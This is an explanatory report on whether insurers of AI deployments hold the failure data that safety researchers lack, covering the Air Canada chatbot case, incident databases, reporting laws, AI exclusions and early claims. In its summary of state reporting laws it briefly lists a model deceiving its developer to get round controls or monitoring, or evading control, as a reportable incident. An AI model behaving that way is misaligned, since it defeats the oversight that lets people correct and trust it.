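# Would insurers of AI deployments hold the failure data that safety research lacks?

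## What failure data is missing, and why would an insurer have it?

Insurance for AI deployments covers businesses that use AI systems (deployers) against losses when those systems fail. Insurers investigate losses before paying for them, so over the years they build up records of what went wrong. Safety researchers have few such records. They can test a model before its release, but afterwards they mostly depend on news reports, which rarely show how often deployed systems fail, why, or at what cost. Some researchers and insurers now hope that claims records could fill this gap.

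A Canadian small-claims case illustrates the gap. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. According to the chatbot's reply, passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid CAD 1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused the reduction. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay CAD 812.02, of which CAD 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

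Nobody outside the company knows why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. It may have been a rule-based program that matched keywords to an outdated script, as the law firm McMillan noted in *A Word of Caution*, rather than AI in the current sense. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, though a spokesperson said its development predated generative AI, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. Two public incident databases still attribute the error to AI, but neither gives a technical cause. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 639*, which rests on press reports, lists the main cause as "AI". An AI-generated summary on the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental body, *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024), attributes the loss to the AI system's "malfunction". If a record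 of the technical cause exists, Air Canada probably has it, since an employee wrote to Moffatt in February 2023 that the company had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

### Five requirements

To learn from such failures, a researcher would need both a count of failures and the exposure, along with causal detail, a representative sample, timely data, and access to it.

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of use during which a failure could occur. Ten wrong answers about refunds are a rate of 1 in 100 if there were a thousand conversations and 1 in 100,000 if there were a million, but a list of ten complaints looks the same in both cases. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents mixes together how readily people report, how much they use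 the system, and how often use leads to harm. For most kinds of AI harm, usage figures are private or do not exist.

Failure rates are easier to calculate for driverless cars, because crashes can be counted per mile driven. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. The study used the mileage to compare the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers, which crash reports alone would not allow. Even with mileage data, severe crashes are so rare that proving a difference in their rate takes hundreds of millions of miles.

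The numerator, the number of failures, can be uncertain too. Mengesha's team searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 full matches for 2025 and estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, since a single entry can cover many users.

Causal detail means enough information to tell one mechanism of failure from another. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) repeat an example of two accidents involving the same driverless vehicle and similar harm, one set off by unexpected braking and the other by a misidentified stop sign. A database that recorded both only as collisions would omit this difference in cause, which is what an engineer could act on. For AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser), Ezell's team want logs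 of all inputs and outputs, the exact model version, and details of the tools. Such logs may not be kept for long. When the team wrote the paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default.

News coverage does not produce a representative sample of failures, which would include the dull ones. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, acknowledges that databases that depend on the media miss unreported incidents and lean towards large, English-speaking companies. Slow harms are also missing. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, notes that a growing dependency on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone would report.

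Failure data needs to be timely because AI products keep changing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and withdrew it about a week later. A report published the following spring would describe a version that is no longer available. Databases usually log an incident by the date of the report, which can be days to months after the event, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Legal rulings can take longer, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which was decided 15 months after the airline's chatbot gave a wrong answer.

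That leaves access, meaning that people outside the company can study the data. Much of the data researchers want already exists. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write that developers and deployers hold detailed logs of their own systems' failures but have no view across the field. (Many of the report's authors work for insurers, brokers or the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, AIUC, an AI insurance start-up.) Lin and colleagues add that the operator with the best usage data and telemetry, the automatic records of a system's behaviour, may also have a stake in what an evaluation finds. Still, *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends asking deployers for their internal audit data as the most direct way to get denominators. Those data can include near misses, which are failures that somebody caught before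 they did harm.

### How a liability policy works

A business with liability insurance pays a premium, and in return the insurer promises to pay what the business legally owes to people it has harmed, up to a limit, and usually to defend it in court. The business pays the first part of each loss, called the deductible. Suppose a retailer has a limit of $2 million and a deductible of $25,000, and its chatbot's bad advice leads to a $100,000 settlement. The retailer pays $25,000 and the insurer pays $75,000. Under this policy, the retailer would pay all of a loss the size of Moffatt's and would have little reason to tell anyone about it.

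For a larger loss, the policyholder has to notify the insurer. Standard American general liability policies require notice of a claim as soon as practicable, according to the trade publication PropertyCasualty360 (2017). An adjuster then investigates and decides what the insurer owes, and the information the insurer collects goes into the claim file. After paying, the insurer can take over the policyholder's claim against whoever caused the loss, which is called subrogation. If an outside firm had supplied a faulty chatbot to an insured airline, the airline's insurer could pay the passenger and then pursue the supplier, so it would have a financial reason to find out why the chatbot failed. Insurers sometimes give up this right in advance. Liberty Mutual's *Commercial General Liability Declarations* (2023), a policy for construction work by the City of Austin, includes a waiver of recovery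 rights among its amendments.

The cover discussed so far pays for harm to others. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own loss, for instance when an AI agent deletes a company's database and the business stops for a day. The two kinds of cover probably produce different records. A company claiming for its own loss has to show what happened, which gives it a reason to hand over logs. A company facing a lawsuit may prefer to leave the cause vague, because a clear account of a fault it knew about would help the other side.

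The data an insurer can get also depends on whom it insures. A deployer's insurer can ask for the customer's conversation, the instructions the deployer gave the model, and what the staff did next. The details of training and of changes to the model stay with the developer, which may have a different insurer or none. Trout and colleagues report that three developers' models underlie more than 80% of deployments. A fault in one of those models could appear as hundreds of small claims spread over a dozen insurers, each of which would take it for a local problem.

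### Why insurers might collect the data, and why they might not

The hopeful argument is that an insurer with thousands of policyholders sees failures across many systems and trades, whereas a deployer knows about its own. The insurer also sees disputes that were settled without reaching the news. Unlike someone collecting news stories, it knows which policyholders had no claims, and it has at least a rough measure of each policyholder's size. It can therefore begin to estimate failure rates.

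Next, the insurer has to find out what happened. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), by the AIUC researcher Trout, cites the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, who liken insurers to courts because an insurer handling a claim must check that the harm is real and work out how far somebody else caused it. The cause could matter more than usual under AI policies. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that begin with a failure at an upstream model developer, since one such failure could cause losses across a whole portfolio of policyholders at once. To enforce that exclusion, an insurer's adjusters must be able to trace an error to its source, which requires logs and information about training.

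Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that insurers profit when losses fall, because lower risk lets them cut premiums to win customers, and each loss they prevent after selling a policy saves them money. In fire insurance, for example, an insurer that covers a whole street gains from the protection one fireproofed house gives its neighbours, while the homeowner gets no reward for it. By the same reasoning, an insurer of a thousand chatbots could afford to look for a common fault that no single deployer would pay to find. Trout's employer, AIUC, stands to gain from this view, though the research predates the job and AIUC did not fund it.

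An insurer may not have this data, because it may need only enough facts to settle a claim. Under the standard form in the Austin policy, the insurer must defend the policyholder against lawsuits over covered harm, but it "may, at our discretion, investigate" what happened. Any inspections it makes are only for judging insurability and setting premiums, and the same clause says it does not make safety inspections. The Moffatt ruling shows how few facts can be enough. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation without learning what sort of program the chatbot was, because the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether in a chatbot or on a static page. An adjuster with that claim would have needed a screenshot, the ticket prices and the bereavement fare.

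*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) draws on cyber insurance, where the lawyers whom insurers supply after an incident sometimes do not want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, in case the record turns up in court. Schwarcz and Wolff think it would be a mistake to count on insurers to collect the failure data. Trout accepts much of this, writing that for liability insurers "sometimes lawyers are a safer investment than investments in safety", and all three want laws that force disclosure.

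They disagree over how much insurers will bother to learn without such laws. One of Trout's own observations seems to help the sceptics. Trout notes that cyber insurance is profitable even though insurers struggle to price individual risks, because company size, scale of deployment and economic sector are good enough proxies in the aggregate. Trout means this as reassurance that insurance can work with crude prices, but an insurer that can make money knowing only a client's size and sector has less need to know why the client's chatbot failed.

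An insurer may keep what it learns to itself. Knowledge of losses lets it price a new kind of risk better than its rivals, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that insurers have historically held on to data they thought gave them such an edge. They say American law allows sharing, since the McCarran-Ferguson Act lets insurers pool claims data. They also argue that insurers gain little by hoarding AI data because it goes out of date within months. That may be right, but failure rates too old for pricing policies are also of little use to researchers studying current systems. A good description of how a failure happened should stay useful for longer.

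A policy's wording can change what the insurer has to find out. Under an ordinary liability policy, the adjuster could stop investigating after seeing a screenshot of a chatbot's error. Armilla, which sells AI cover, has said its policy would have paid for Air Canada's loss if the chatbot was found to have performed worse than expected, according to *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*, a Financial Times article on Armilla's own site. Michael Giuliano of the broker McGill and Partners compared the product to a performance guarantee in an interview on the website of GARP, an association of risk professionals. To settle a claim on those terms, somebody has to establish how often the chatbot was expected to err and how often it did, over a known number of conversations.

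## Who keeps records of AI failures now?

Claims records would help safety researchers only where they add to what others already collect. Public databases collect press reports of AI incidents, and companies log what their own systems do. Since January 2026, California has required a few developers to report the most serious incidents to the state. New York, Illinois and the European Union have also passed reporting laws, though most of those requirements take effect later.

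### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020 and collects cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. People submit cases, mostly from press coverage, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part to include them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field, this process produces better records but slows the work.

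The OECD's monitor uses software to search the news in many languages. It logged 435 incidents in January 2026, a record at the time, and averaged 326 a month over half a year. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 in all of 2025, a total the OECD's monitor reaches in about five weeks at its average pace. Both databases count incidents that made the news and passed a filter, and the difference in filters probably explains much of the gap.

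The 362 incidents recorded for 2025 were 55% more than the 233 for 2024, but the failure rate did not necessarily rise. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, incidents per use fell by 22%. The totals also change because editors keep adding incidents to earlier years.

Surveys of companies don't depend on journalists. When Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey polled business leaders, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in 2025, the same share as the year before. Within that group, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. If the 8% held for 10,000 businesses, 800 would have had an incident within a year, more than twice the AI Incident Database's total. Most such cases presumably never reach the press. However, the survey covers only incidents that executives know about and are willing to admit, and the answers don't include technical causes.

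So the databases do well on access, since anyone can read them, and reasonably well on speed, but fall short on the other three requirements.

### Setting incidents against usage

Trout and colleagues wanted to measure AI incidents relative to AI use, as road deaths are measured per mile driven, but AI use has no single unit. They therefore built an index of incidents and an index of usage, set both to 1 in 2023, and compared their growth up to 2025.

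The incident index is the average of four series: the number of AI Incident Database entries about generative or frontier AI, the number of lawsuits over such systems, and one series each from OpenAI's and Anthropic's public disclosures, such as the number of accounts Anthropic banned. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the tokens (fragments of text) that models process, and business spending on access to models, which counts twice.

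By 2025 the incident index was 3.77 and the usage index was 19.26. Their ratio was 0.196, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% in two years. The team recalculated the ratio without each series in turn, and it stayed between 0.11 and 0.31. When they left out two series at a time, the ratio still fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception excluded both the database entries and the lawsuits, and so relied only on company disclosures, which had very little data for 2023.

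These checks make it unlikely that one odd source produced the result, but they cannot rule out a bias that affects the whole comparison. Trout's team suspect that the press reports a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would lower the ratio even if systems failed as often as before. The ratio's denominator is also a problem because it counts tokens. Newer "reasoning" models can use many times more tokens on the same task, so measured usage can rise sharply while the number of tasks stays flat.

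The company disclosures also mix harms that happened with harms that the company prevented, such as a scam that ended when Anthropic banned the account. Trout and colleagues argue that this inflates the incident index, so the real improvement is larger than the measured one. But every series starts from a base of 1, which cancels out a constant overcount, so their argument works only if prevented harms made up a growing share of the total.

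The size of the improvement depends heavily on which count of failures is divided by which measure of use. In the only comparison that takes both numbers from one company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12% in a year. Dividing AI Incident Database entries by business spending gives a fall of 91% over two years, or roughly 70% a year.

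Trout and colleagues call the finding directional. They have only three yearly data points, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how often AI fails inside businesses, which have reputations to protect. AIUC, which produced the analysis, also sells AI insurance and benefits if the technology looks insurable. Usage does seem to have grown faster than publicised incidents. But the index counts copyright suits and banned accounts as incidents, so it is a poor guide to whether a company's chatbot now makes fewer mistakes per conversation.

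### What companies log for themselves

A deployer's own logs come closest to what a researcher would want, because they can hold the failures, exposure and technical detail in one place and are available immediately.

Even so, a log of an AI agent's actions becomes a record of its failures only once somebody identifies which outputs were wrong. Trout and colleagues point out that agents often fail silently, producing plausible mistakes while appearing to work normally. If an agent puts the wrong tax code on invoices, its log will be full of apparently successful entries. The deployer might find out at the end of the tax year, when a customer complains, or never. Unless the deployer regularly checks a sample of the agent's work, it may not know how often the agent fails.

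Companies publish little of what they log. Developers do release some counts, such as the number of reports they send to the US clearing house for child abuse material, but these counts mostly concern misuse by customers. They can also rise sharply for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2024 OpenAI dropped a feature that let search engines find shared ChatGPT conversations, and removed the existing links in bulk. Those removals made up more than 80% of the moderation actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year, so Trout's team left them out.

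Developers are also disclosing less. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, with large gaps in what they disclose about what happens after a model's release. Trout and colleagues doubt that any voluntary scheme would persuade developers to share near misses that could embarrass them, and conclude that some disclosure must be compulsory.

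Insurers do not start with access to these logs either. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from CSIS, a Washington think tank that wants a national incident database, treats this as the most basic obstacle to insuring AI. Insurers cannot see which models their policyholders run, what they use them for, or whether their stated safeguards exist. An insurer with fifty chatbot claims might not know whether they involved one model or ten.

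### Reports that the law requires

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. MultiState (2025), which follows state legislation, stresses that the law is aimed at developers instead of the businesses that use AI tools with their customers. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

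- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and does harm. The term covers a single incident that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property losses. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
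- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception trigger can apply before anyone has been harmed. An AI agent that wipes a company's customer records, costing the company $20 million, meets none of these conditions, and neither does a chatbot that misstates a refund policy. Some deaths may not be reportable either. CSIS mentions the suit against OpenAI by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. A death like that would be reportable only if it counted as a "loss of control," a term the law does not define.

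California's law requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Trout and colleagues would like each incident record to include the model and product version, the estimated loss, the root cause if known, and evidence such as logs of the agent's tool calls. A developer could comply with the law without giving researchers any of these details.

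Researchers could not read the reports, because the law exempts them from public records requests. State officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor and other agencies, but CalMatters (2025) notes that even these copies may omit what companies call trade secrets. Outsiders can hope for an anonymised summary, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It may contain very little, because the law covers so few companies and sets such high thresholds.

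New York's RAISE Act is much like California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the same four kinds of incident as California's. Frontier developers will report to the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says the act gives wider access to incident reports than California does. The reports will contain as little detail as California's, since the form described by IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, has the same four items.

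Illinois also set a 72-hour reporting deadline. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027 too, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's four triggers almost word for word. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, and are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The first anonymised summary is not due until January 2029. A large developer that fails to report faces a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. From 2028, large developers must also hire outside auditors and publish a redacted audit report. The audits check compliance with the law's safety and transparency rules but do not count failures among a developer's customers.

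Article 73 of the EU's AI Act comes nearer to covering ordinary failures. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that sells it under its own name, to report serious incidents to a regulator. High-risk systems include certain uses in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Under the act as adopted in 2024, an incident is serious if it causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A recruitment tool that rejected applicants because of their ethnicity would therefore probably qualify, even if nobody was injured and no single loss was large. The article does not cover an airline's refund chatbot, which is not a high-risk system.

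An amending law known as the digital omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, has delayed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, will apply from 2 August 2028. Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, so substantial reporting under it will probably not begin before those dates.

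The omnibus may make the eventual data more useful to the people allowed to see it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says one body, the EU's AI Office, will supervise systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The office will also receive serious incident reports, so it could notice the same fault occurring in several countries. But Trout and colleagues expect much of the data collected under the act to stay with regulators.

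### Failures that leave no outside record

Suppose a hotel chain's AI agent misreads a cancellation rule and issues 3,000 refunds of $200 each that the chain did not owe, a loss of $600,000. No guest has a reason to complain, so no journalist hears about it. The loss is far too small to require a report under the American laws, and the EU does not class a booking agent as high-risk. The chain's logs contain every step, but its engineers only rewrite the agent's instructions. A month later, another chain's agent that uses the same model may make the same mistake, and the model's developer may never learn of either case.

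Researchers currently have no source that covers such failures and their causes across many deployers and models. An insurer would hear about the hotel chain's loss if the chain made a claim, which it would do only if it had a policy that covered the loss.

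## Which AI losses are insured, and what claims have been made?

The hotel chain's insurance would probably not cover the 3,000 refunds its AI agent issued by mistake. General liability insurance covers injuries, property damage and a few other harms to outsiders, but the chain lost only its own money. A cyber policy normally requires a failure of computer security, and a crime policy requires a crime. The chain would have no claim to make, so its insurers would not learn about the failure.

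At the end of 2026, most business insurance policies do not mention AI. Dozens of insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude it, and a handful of specialist insurers sell policies that explicitly cover it.

### Silent cover

Most business insurance policies use wording that predates generative AI and neither mentions nor excludes AI losses. The insurance industry calls this silent cover. For example, if a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, a general liability policy would normally pay for the injury whether the robot's AI or its brakes were at fault. The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) write in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that several existing forms of liability insurance already cover AI in this way.

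For *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a research institute, read the policy wording that insurers file with American state regulators. Some insurers exclude AI and some cover it, as Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. Romanosky and Robinson inferred by elimination that the rest, the largest group, had taken no position. Those insurers may well pay AI claims, but disputes are more likely because nobody wrote the policies with AI in mind.

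CSIS reproduces a chart in which the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, set 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of corporate policy. It marks 13 of the 112 combinations as available, 9 as limited and 90 as excluded. Even a healthy market would have many exclusions, since each kind of policy is meant for only some risks. Employment insurance, for example, isn't expected to pay for a patent dispute. If each risk had full cover under exactly one kind of policy, 98 of the 112 combinations would still be exclusions, so the number of exclusions doesn't by itself show that insurers are retreating, as CSIS suggests. The chart is more useful for showing where cover exists. General and product liability policies cover injury and property damage from AI defects, cyber policies cover privacy and security breaches, and employment practices policies cover discrimination by hiring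 tools. Some AI risks have no cover under any of the eight kinds of policy.

Silent cover leads to claims, but the insurer may never have asked whether the policyholder uses AI. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 people and firms in that market. According to the association's summary, which CSIS quotes, most answers rested on opinion because respondents had little data. Insurers often could not tell whether a policyholder used AI in its ordinary business, and they collected little information about AI use when selling policies.

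Without that information, an insurer cannot work out a useful failure rate. Ten chatbot claims from 5,000 insured retailers give a rate of 0.2%, but if only 500 of those retailers run a chatbot, the rate among those 500 is 2%. Some insurers have started asking applicants about AI. Beazley's underwriters, the staff who decide whom to insure and at what price, now require applicants to answer structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover.

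### Exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that most American property and casualty insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Insurance Journal lists with Verisk's descriptions:

- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
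- CG 40 48 removes cover for personal and advertising injury only.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that deals with products and completed work.

None of these would matter much if a chatbot misstated a refund rule. The customer would lose money but suffer no injury, property damage or defamation, so general liability insurance probably would not pay anyway. Such a claim fits better under professional liability insurance, which covers negligent advice and services.

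An exclusion from the insurer W.R. Berkley bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. It applies to professional liability policies and to policies for company directors and people who manage others' money. CSIS points out that the insurer could refuse payment if a claimant merely alleged that AI was involved. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion also bars claims over a business's failure to spot AI-generated content from someone else.

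CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG are among the groups that have filed. In April, the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. One insurance group can file through several subsidiaries in many states, so the approval rate does not measure the share of businesses that will lose cover.

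An insurer may also get approval for an exclusion and never use it. AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them, and RAND had no figures either. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption in most kinds of policy, but she thinks some insurers will hesitate because a policy with a broad AI exclusion is harder to sell. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Instead of excluding AI, some insurers have capped AI cover at a small fraction of the policy's overall limit.

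A broad exclusion hurts researchers because it removes the policyholder's reason to report a failure and the insurer's reason to investigate it. Suppose an accountancy firm's AI tool miscalculates a client's tax, and the client demands $400,000. Under a silent policy, the firm notifies its insurer, and an adjuster investigates at least enough to decide what to pay. Under Berkley's wording, the firm can expect no payout, so it may settle with the client without telling its insurer. If it does report the claim, the adjuster can reject it once they see that the client's letter mentions AI, without finding out what went wrong. The firm might also leave out the tool and blame an employee's miscalculation. If the insurer believed this and paid, its records would attribute the loss to human error.

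A narrow exclusion could have the opposite effect when a claim is large enough to dispute. An American insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies. One relying on an ISO form would have to show that the harm arose from generative AI rather than older software or a person's mistake, and both sides might hire experts to trace the fault. McMullin says there is no leading case yet on how courts will read the new exclusions, so it is unclear how much proof courts will require.

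### Policies that cover AI by name

Affirmative cover gives an insurer a reason to ask about AI from the start. The event that triggers payment then largely determines what the insurer measures.

Munich Re's aiSure pays when an AI system performs below a threshold agreed in advance. CSIS mentions one such policy for a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re evaluated itself. Suppose a similar policy allows a retailer's refund chatbot to give wrong answers in up to 2% of conversations, and someone checks 1,000 conversations a month. If 35 contain a wrong answer, the measured rate is 3.5% and the policy pays, even if no customer has complained.

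The record would then contain a true failure rate, provided the sample is large enough. Even if the true error rate were exactly 2%, chance alone would produce 24 or more errors in about one month in five. An insurer that pays based on a measured rate also does not need to find out why the rate rose.

Testudo, a start-up, insures companies against lawsuits over their use of generative AI. If one of the retailer's customers sued, Testudo's file would contain the complaint, the legal costs and any settlement, but probably little about the other 34 wrong answers. It might contain more detail than a monthly check would about the error that led to the lawsuit, but only if the cause of that error mattered to the case.

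Armilla, whose chatbot cover depends on performance, examines a system's architecture, training data, setting and controls to price the risk. It considers claims history too backward-looking to use alone. AIUC tests AI agents against its own standard before insuring them. These evaluations could be more useful to researchers than the claims, since they include policyholders that never have a loss. But they are also part of what the two companies sell, so the companies have a reason to keep the results private.

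CFC, a specialist insurer in London, wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026. Such wording mainly settles whether an existing policy applies to AI, so cover is probably still triggered by the same events as before, such as a negligence claim or a security breach. Coalition's additions are narrower. Since 2024, its cyber policies have expressly covered security failures involving AI and payments made by people deceived by a deepfake. Those claims would mostly involve criminals' use of AI, and less often a mistake by the policyholder's own system.

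The specialist market is small. According to CSIS, coverage is capped at $25 million to $50 million per policyholder. When RAND did its study, no insurer had filed a standalone AI policy in the "admitted" market, where insurers generally have to submit their policy wording to state regulators. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check exactly what a specialist policy covers.

The businesses that buy this cover are also unlikely to be typical users of AI. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in six countries, more than 90% saw a need for AI cover, and interest tended to be higher at firms that used generative AI heavily or had already had a serious incident. If those firms buy first, AI will appear to fail more often in claims data than it does in the average business. Technical checks before a sale would have the opposite effect by excluding the worst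 systems. To tell which effect was larger, a researcher would need to know how many applicants an insurer had rejected and why.

### The claims so far

Insurers have published very little about AI claims. Much of what is public comes from Allianz Commercial, which insures businesses and released a report on AI losses on 19 November 2026. According to its press release, published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Allianz* (2026), AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers on current claims data. Allianz is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros, but the release does not give the number of claims.

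Allianz attributes the low ranking partly to the way insurers label claims. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that most insurers are not yet set up to track losses involving AI, so they record them as cyber, product liability or directors' liability losses. When employees use AI tools without permission, the policyholder may also not know that AI was involved. Chubb likewise expects many AI incidents to look like familiar claims for fraud, privacy breaches or negligent advice.

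Another insurer, AXA XL, described four ways AI could cause a loss: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at an AI provider. Each would involve different policies (Hinton, 2026, *One AI Failure, Four Policies*). An insurer might handle the four in different departments and never compare them.

Allianz now plans to track AI claims by cause across all its kinds of insurance. Its report sorts AI losses into four categories:

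- In a direct AI loss, the system's own output or action is the main cause. In one example, the victim of a truck crash alleged that a driver-assistance system had failed to detect a vehicle in the blind spot.
- An AI-related loss arises from the business around the technology. Examples include lawsuits by shareholders who say that executives exaggerated what a company's AI could do, known as AI washing.
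- An AI-accelerated loss happens when criminals use AI to attack or defraud a business.
- An AI-dependency loss starts with something else, such as an outage, and grows because the business relied on AI. When a cyber incident took down one retailer's supply-chain platform, its warehouses had to fall back on paper, which led to picking errors and delays.

Safety researchers would mostly want data from the first category, which may not grow the fastest. Investors filed 22 AI-related securities class actions in the United States in the first eight months of 2026, up from 16 in all of 2025 and seven in 2023. Those suits provide plenty of information about what executives told shareholders, but probably much less about how a model failed. A rising total of "AI claims" could include few model failures, and researchers couldn't tell unless insurers reported the categories separately.

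Michael Daum, who leads Allianz Commercial's work on AI claims, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but Allianz sells insurance, and its argument rests largely on reasons why AI would be hard to spot in a claim. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a large grey area in which AI probably played a role but nobody can prove it. An insurer could estimate the size of this area by checking a random sample of a thousand closed claims for AI involvement. In the report's survey of 250 insurance professionals in 25 countries, conducted with the trade blog The D&O Diary, 86% expected AI claims to have a major impact on directors' liability insurance. This is weaker evidence because it is a forecast.

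Romanosky and Robinson looked for a history of AI losses in public sources. Of the 713 generative AI incidents they examined in the AI Incident Database, 599 (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Of 249 lawsuits in a separate database of AI litigation, 150 (60%) accused developers of infringing intellectual property or training their models improperly. The other 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits include mistakes by businesses' chatbots and agents. Companies that use AI "barely register" in these data, according to *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026). Neither database can show how many losses reached an insurer.

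The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found more than 700 American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025, nearly three times RAND's total, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Only 23% were patent or copyright cases. The findings come from Hill and Pocock's *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a report Gallagher Re produced with MIT and Testudo. Testudo compiled the lawsuit data and sells insurance against such suits.

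The gap probably comes from what each database counts as an AI case. CSIS reports that Testudo's cumulative total grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. If the 2025 total was about 700, there were about 65 suits by 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, which suggests that Testudo defines AI cases broadly. CSIS also cites a Wolfe Research estimate of about 800 AI-related consumer lawsuits against American businesses in 2025 alone. An insurer pricing cover for a chatbot would start from a different number of lawsuits depending on which source it used.

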